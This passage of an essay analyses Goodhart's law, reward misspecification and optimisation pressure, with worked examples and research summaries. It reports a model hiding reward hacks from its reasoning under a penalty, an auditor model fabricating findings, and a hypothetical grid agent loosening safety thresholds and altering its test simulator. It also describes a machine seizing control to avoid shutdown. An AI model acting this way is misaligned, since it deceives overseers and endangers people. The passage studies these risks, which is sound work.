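A penalty can also shift a dimension that the score ignores. Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) alongside its Gemini 4 Argon model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the model's safety card on a small earlier training run that was not part of any production model. That run applied a penalty for reward hacking directly to the model's written reasoning.

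During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

These percentages are shares of all hacks, not of all solutions. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, hacks the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while hacks it mentioned fell by only about 10 per cent. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less often. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty also caused the increase in hacking.

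A model can avoid such a penalty either by not hacking or by hacking without mentioning it, and the second lets it keep the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes this as a general weakness of scores that give different behaviours the same number. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive equal scores, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce.

### Unscored qualities that improved or hardly moved

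Training on a score can also improve qualities that the score doesn't measure separately. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. Their first two rewards were based on each investigation by itself, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established.

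Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and used harmless models in half of the training so that the auditor would not raise false alarms. Audit quality rose to 72.7, above the 68.0 of the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The realism of the investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although they had not optimised it separately. The same covariance that can spread flattery probably spread a good quality here, because realistic investigations also tend to be better ones and the judge therefore preferred them.

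Other unscored qualities may hardly change. A Google DeepMind team compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pretraining and *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The production versions had also gone through later stages, including reinforcement learning. The team tested how the models handled ethical dilemmas, how often they refused harmless requests or complied with harmful ones, and how often they cheated on a programming task. It also checked for problem behaviours in responses to 50,000 real user prompts. Each model's two versions behaved very similarly in all of these tests.

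This is limited evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning routinely drives everything outside its score to extremes. The team didn't list what the later stages rewarded, so some of these qualities may have been in the score. Two opposite effects could also have cancelled out. The team was surprised by the result and warns that it may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini.

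## Whether the argument needs heavy tails or powerful search

One language model stopped answering legal questions after it trained on a narrow score, while in other experiments the unscored qualities improved or hardly moved. An argument that predicts harm must therefore rest on premises that hold in some cases and fail in others. Russell's worry needs five:

1. Options have many features that people care about.
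2. The score depends on only a few of them.
3. Raising the score changes some of the others.
4. The search goes far enough to make those changes large.
5. Large changes are bad.

Heavy tails don't appear in the list, and search power appears only in the fourth premise, which doesn't say how much is enough.

### Many features, few of them scored

Few people dispute that many features matter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* adds that human preferences are vague and depend on context, and that people make systematically inconsistent choices in experiments, so a complete list of what matters may not exist even for one person. The argument doesn't need a long list, though, because neglecting one feature can be enough, as it was when Midas neglected his food. A longer list makes trouble more likely because each ignored feature could have a harmful link to the score. If each has an independent 1 per cent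 chance of such a link, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent for 100 features and 99 per cent for 500.

The argument doesn't need to assume that the score depends on only a few features, because a score that covers everything can still be wrong about a single option. In an example from Cross and colleagues, an AI agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9 (both trains go straight on), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns) and 0 (both turn and crash). The agent's score matches the first three values but gives the crash 1.0, so the agent crashes the trains.

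Testing may not reveal such an error. Thirty switches have about a billion combinations of settings, and if a score misjudges one combination, a test on a million random ones would miss the error 99.9 per cent of the time.

Cross and colleagues prove that if values run from 0 to 1 and people consider no option perfect, an error about one option can be enough for disaster. If people value some options at a perfect 1, the score has to be wrong about all of those and at least one more, since otherwise a perfect option would tie with the disaster. Disaster therefore requires more errors when many outcomes are perfect. The proof also requires true value to take at least three different levels. For options that vary continuously, a narrow spike in the score at the worst option is enough, however accurate the score is elsewhere, though Cross and colleagues admit that such a spike is not particularly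 natural.

If the score rises with every feature people care about, as in the restaurant example, the very worst result requires an odd feasible set. The set must contain an option for which switching to any alternative with different features would make at least one feature better and at least one worse.

### Parameters are not outcomes

The third premise, coupling, faces an objection from deep learning. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, without scoring them individually. Trained networks mostly don't have extreme parameters, though we might expect them to if optimisation drove unspecified variables to extremes. In one standard setup, the average change in a parameter during training shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider.

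The reply is that people care about what a network does, and tiny changes in its parameters can add up, like the pollution from the factory's 1,000 chimneys. If an output is the sum of a million independent, normally distributed parameters, raising each by 0.01 standard deviations raises the output by 10 of its own standard deviations. With 100 million parameters, raising each by 0.001 has the same effect.

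Another part of the objection is harder to answer. Even if training optimises a model heavily for a score, the model itself may not look for ways to raise it. OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained extensively to predict text, but if someone asks it to choose its own training data, it doesn't default to the most predictable text. Similarly, people's visual systems work to reduce prediction errors, but people don't sit all day in dark rooms, where there are few surprises.

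This weakens the link between a training score and the plans a finished model makes. Marklund and colleagues also don't settle whether this link holds. They note that developers often stop training early and then freeze the model, so it isn't explicitly optimising anything when people use it, though some researchers worry that it may act as if it were. But even if the objection is right, training can still remove qualities it selects against. The legal model could stop answering without having any goal of its own, because training favoured longer text.

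*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues, more worryingly, that even a perfect objective would not guarantee the behaviour people want, because the trained model falls short of it. The model's network can't represent every function, its data are limited, and training ends before it finds the best parameters. This gap weakens Russell's argument because training usually stops short of the extreme, but strengthens it because the model may be optimizing for something nobody specified.

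### Would an uncertain agent hold back?

The forum post *AGI is likely to be cautious* disputes the fourth premise. It argues that an optimiser is likely to set ignored variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly. A machine maximising paperclip production can't rule out unknown physics that would undermine its plan, or distant rivals who would notice the plan's power output and destroy the machine. It would therefore learn first and prefer changes it could reverse.

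For example, suppose an irreversible plan yields 100 units with 90 per cent probability and nothing otherwise. Acting at once yields 90 on average. If the machine first finds out whether the plan works, and can switch to a safe plan worth 60 when it doesn't, it gets 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96 on average. The machine should investigate first if investigating reduces the yield by less than 6 units.

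But these units measure the machine's own score, so they leave out any harm the score ignores. Commenters under the post reply that gathering information can require extreme steps. To look for distant rivals, the machine might use a large part of the Earth's resources to build a telescope. It might also take control of the planet so nobody could switch it off, which would not be extreme on a cosmic scale. Another commenter expects a reckless machine to defeat the cautious ones eventually.

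A commenter defends the post by pointing out that classical optimisation lets the searcher set any variable to any value at any time, whereas real actions can close off later choices. The commenter suspects that irreversible states are more common at extremes, but calls this part of the argument handwavy. The post includes the caveat that caution may not make people safer, because a machine that had stored human DNA might treat eliminating humanity as reversible.

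Another suggestion is to remove systems' reason to make far-reaching plans. A factory could divide its work into short tasks, such as cutting or folding wire, and give them to systems that forget everything between sessions. One commenter doubts the idea and asks how much of an economy's valuable work can be divided this way.

### A modest target

As with Yudkowsky's cauldron, asking for less doesn't necessarily keep a machine away from extremes. Suppose an AI is supposed to make 15 widgets, and its score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number it makes. Let m be the average of v. Then v − 15 = (v − m) + (m − 15), and squaring and averaging gives

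average score = −(m − 15)² − variance of v

because the cross term, 2(v − m)(m − 15), averages zero. Once m is 15, the AI can raise its score only by reducing the variance, and it will push the variance to an unusually low value if it can. It might build spare capacity, take control of its supply chain or remove people who could get in the way.

The gains soon become tiny. Cutting the standard deviation from 2 to 1 raises the score by 3, while cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it by only 0.03. An exact optimiser will make both cuts if neither is penalised. If the score also subtracted 0.1 for each halving, an AI that started at 2 would stop after three halvings, at 0.25. A small penalty on effort can therefore limit how far an AI pursues a modest goal, as long as the penalty covers the methods the AI would use.

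### Are large changes bad?

Large changes in ignored dimensions are sometimes welcome. For example, selecting broilers for faster growth also reduced greenhouse gas emissions per unit of weight. Neth says that minimising every ignored feature has "bad vibes", but he needs his balance conditions to show that it makes people worse off.

Marklund and colleagues start from the broader assumption that, in the situations they consider, the vast majority of outcomes are worth close to nothing, while a system without any skill leaves the world roughly as it is. That is much better than most of those outcomes, so the danger comes from skill, as with their humanoid robots.

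Their example is a coding agent that manages the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The score improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An agent that acted at random would probably cause only minor problems, since even writing a change that the company accepts takes considerable skill.

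Engineers could fix this score once they had seen the problem, but they might not be able to anticipate all the other ways of getting a high score.

### When true value falls without limit

If true value falls without limit as the score rises, tails matter to the argument again, in a relative sense, because the tail of the error (score minus true value) must be at least as heavy as the score's. Suppose that every option above some score has a negative true value. For any x above that score, an option that scores more than x also has an error of more than x, so errors above x are at least as common as scores above x.

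The bakery's loaves fit this pattern. A loaf with score s has a true value of s − 0.2 · (s² − 1), so the error is 0.2 · (s² − 1), which eventually outgrows s. Both tails are light, but an error above 10 (probability about 9 × 10⁻¹³) is roughly 100 billion times as likely as a score above 10 (probability about 8 × 10⁻²⁴).

*Take Goodhart Seriously* suggests that whether optimisation helps or harms depends mainly on the relative weight of the tails. In the bakery example, though, saying that the error has a heavier tail only redescribes the burnt loaves without explaining why they burn. The bakery would learn more by tasting some of the dark loaves.

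The paper also argues that the error is unlikely to have the thinner tail, because it can grow along any of the many dimensions that the score leaves unconstrained. But a large number of dimensions does not by itself give the error a heavy tail. The sum of any fixed number of light-tailed errors is light-tailed, even if the errors depend on one another. Suppose the score is the sum of true value and 99 errors, all independent and each following a standard bell curve. True value then makes up only 1 per cent of a high score on average, and the best-scoring of a billion options has an average true value of 0.6, compared with 6.1 if the score had no error. Average true value still rises without limit as selection gets stronger. More dimensions do make it more likely that at least one of the errors has a heavy tail.

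Whether a tail is heavy also depends on the scale. A score that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ has a heavy tail. Its natural logarithm exceeds y with probability e^(−3y), so the logarithm has a light tail, but ranking options by it picks the same winner. We therefore can't predict harm from the weight of a score's tail without an assumption about how the score relates to true value, such as an independent error.

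When the feasible set is bounded, the weight of the score's tail doesn't determine whether losses occur. A continuous score has a maximum on such a set (if the set includes its boundary), and the probability of exceeding it is zero, so the tail is always light. Losses still occur in some cases, such as the recommender service described by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose true value falls from 18 to 14.1. A bounded set rules out unlimited losses, but people could still lose everything they care about.

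### Errors that depend on true value

Much of the work on tails assumes that the error is independent of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and conclude that dependence doesn't change the kind of result when both tails are light.

Their proof covers a narrower case. They assume that true value and error are jointly normal with averages of 0, and that true value has the larger variance. Let a be the variance of true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For a high threshold m, the average true value of the options that score above it is then approximately

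m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the fraction is 0.67 if c = 0, 0.6 if c = 0.5 and 1 if c = −0.5. True value rises in all three cases, but dependence changes how fast. Among the top scorers, the correlation between score and true value still approaches zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination *benign Goodhart*.

The assumption about variances keeps a + c above zero. Without it, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so true value falls without limit even though both tails are light. But a + c is also the covariance between score and true value across all options. In this example their correlation is −0.35 before any selection, so anyone who checked the score on ordinary options could see that it was bad.

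Joint normality is the more important assumption because it rules out a bend like the one in the bakery example. In that example, true value has a variance of 1.08 and error has a variance of 0.08, so the condition on variances is met, but true value still falls.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger for options with low true value. True value averages 1 across all options. If errors exceed x with probability 1/x², the options that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. If that probability is 1/x⁴, a lighter tail, the average is about 0.00000001. Under the dependence they chose, an error of a given size goes with a lower true value when the tail is lighter. So how error depends on true value can matter more than how heavy the tail is.

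### How much search it takes

Corners of the feasible set can be practically impossible to find by chance even when they are easy to calculate. In a cube with 100 dimensions, each running from 0 to 1, the probability that a random point lies within 0.05 of a given corner on every dimension is 0.05¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁰. The cube has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, but the chance of landing that close to at least one of them is only 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

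If the score is the sum of the 100 coordinates, the best of a billion random points scores about 67. Its coordinates average 0.67, so most of them are not extreme. Linear programming finds the corner where the score is 100. Even someone who knows only that the score is linear can find this corner with 101 evaluations, one at a starting point and one after changing each coordinate. If the evaluations are precise enough, they also reveal any tiny accidental weights, and exact optimisation then pushes the dimensions with those weights to their limits too.

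The number of options a system examines is therefore a poor measure of its search power. When dimensions compete for a scarce resource, a series of small improvements can push the ignored dimensions to their minimum. But one misjudged setting among a billion railway settings may be as hard to find as the secret pattern of 30 dimensions.

Greater capability can also make smaller flaws in a score matter. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a model optimising code. It may write a sophisticated program that passes every test and does extremely well on benchmarks, but has a subtle bug that appears only on an untested input. The same tests might have been good enough for a weaker model that could write only simple programs.

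### How much information a safe score needs

Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information about people's values a score must contain if an agent is going to optimise it exactly. Their lower bound, in bits, has the form

information ≥ K / p

Here p is the highest average probability, across all the environments a capable agent might face, with which the agent could bring about any one particular outcome. K is a divergence that compares the lowest value that counts as safe with roughly what an agent achieves by optimising an unrelated score. If these two values are 0.5 and 0.001, K is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the score must then contain at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes.

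The division by p arises because people write the score before they know which outcomes will be possible. In the simplest version of the model, outcomes belong to a billion groups, only one of which turns out to be attainable, and the agent chooses the highest-scoring outcome in that group. Since nobody knows in advance which group that is, the score must contain information about all of them.

This bound assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. A second version groups outcomes into clusters and assigns each cluster one value, so p becomes the probability of reaching a particular cluster. Marklund and colleagues argue that p could still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But if people's values divided the possibilities into broad clusters, and an agent could reach a given cluster half the time, the same formula would give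 a requirement of only 8 bits.

They suggest that a safe score for a coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes. But by their formula, the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, identifying one takes about 10 bits. Their estimate therefore holds only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

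The bound also applies only to a fixed score. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep learning from people as it acts and ask about outcomes it is unsure of, so the initial score would not have to contain everything.

### Why limited capability helps

Under Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' law, restrained optimisation can make even a poor score useful. The law comes from a model in which the agent trades off a higher score against divergence from its starting behaviour. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λ · score), where λ measures optimisation pressure, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

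Suppose half of an agent's policies are worth 0.4, nearly all the others are worth 0.6, and both kinds have accurate scores. One policy in a million is a disaster worth −1, but its score is 1.

| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Chance of the disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 0.59 |
| 30 | 25% | 0.21 |
| 40 | 95% | −0.91 |

At first the agent mostly moves from policies worth 0.4 to those worth 0.6. As the pressure rises, the disaster's higher score outweighs its rarity. Every value lies between −1 and 1, so this doesn't depend on heavy tails. The average is better at a pressure of 20 than at 10, although the disaster is already about 60 times as likely, so someone watching only the average would see no reason to stop.

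### The cases compared

The need for heavy tails or strong search depends on how the score and the ignored dimension are related.

| Case | Does the ignored dimension become extreme? | Does this take a heavy tail? | Does this take strong search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dimension is independent of the score | No more often than by chance | Tails make no difference | Search makes no difference |
| The dimension and the score are correlated bell curves | Often, if the correlation is about 0.5 or more | No | Yes, about a billion draws at a correlation of 0.5 |
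| The score is true value plus an independent error | The model has no separate dimensions | Yes, for selection to become useless | No, keeping 1 option in 940 is already too selective in the power-law example |
| The relationship bends, as with the burnt loaf | Yes | No | Yes, about a billion draws in the example and far more for a weaker curve |
| The dimensions compete for a scarce resource | Yes, it falls to its minimum | No | No, small improvements are enough if they continue to the end |
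| A linear score has a tiny accidental weight | Yes, it goes to a limit | No | It takes exact optimisation, which is often cheap |
| The score's errors lie close to ordinary options | Not necessarily | No | It takes a search that can follow a direction |
| The score overrates one isolated disaster | Not necessarily | No | Yes, unless something guides the search |
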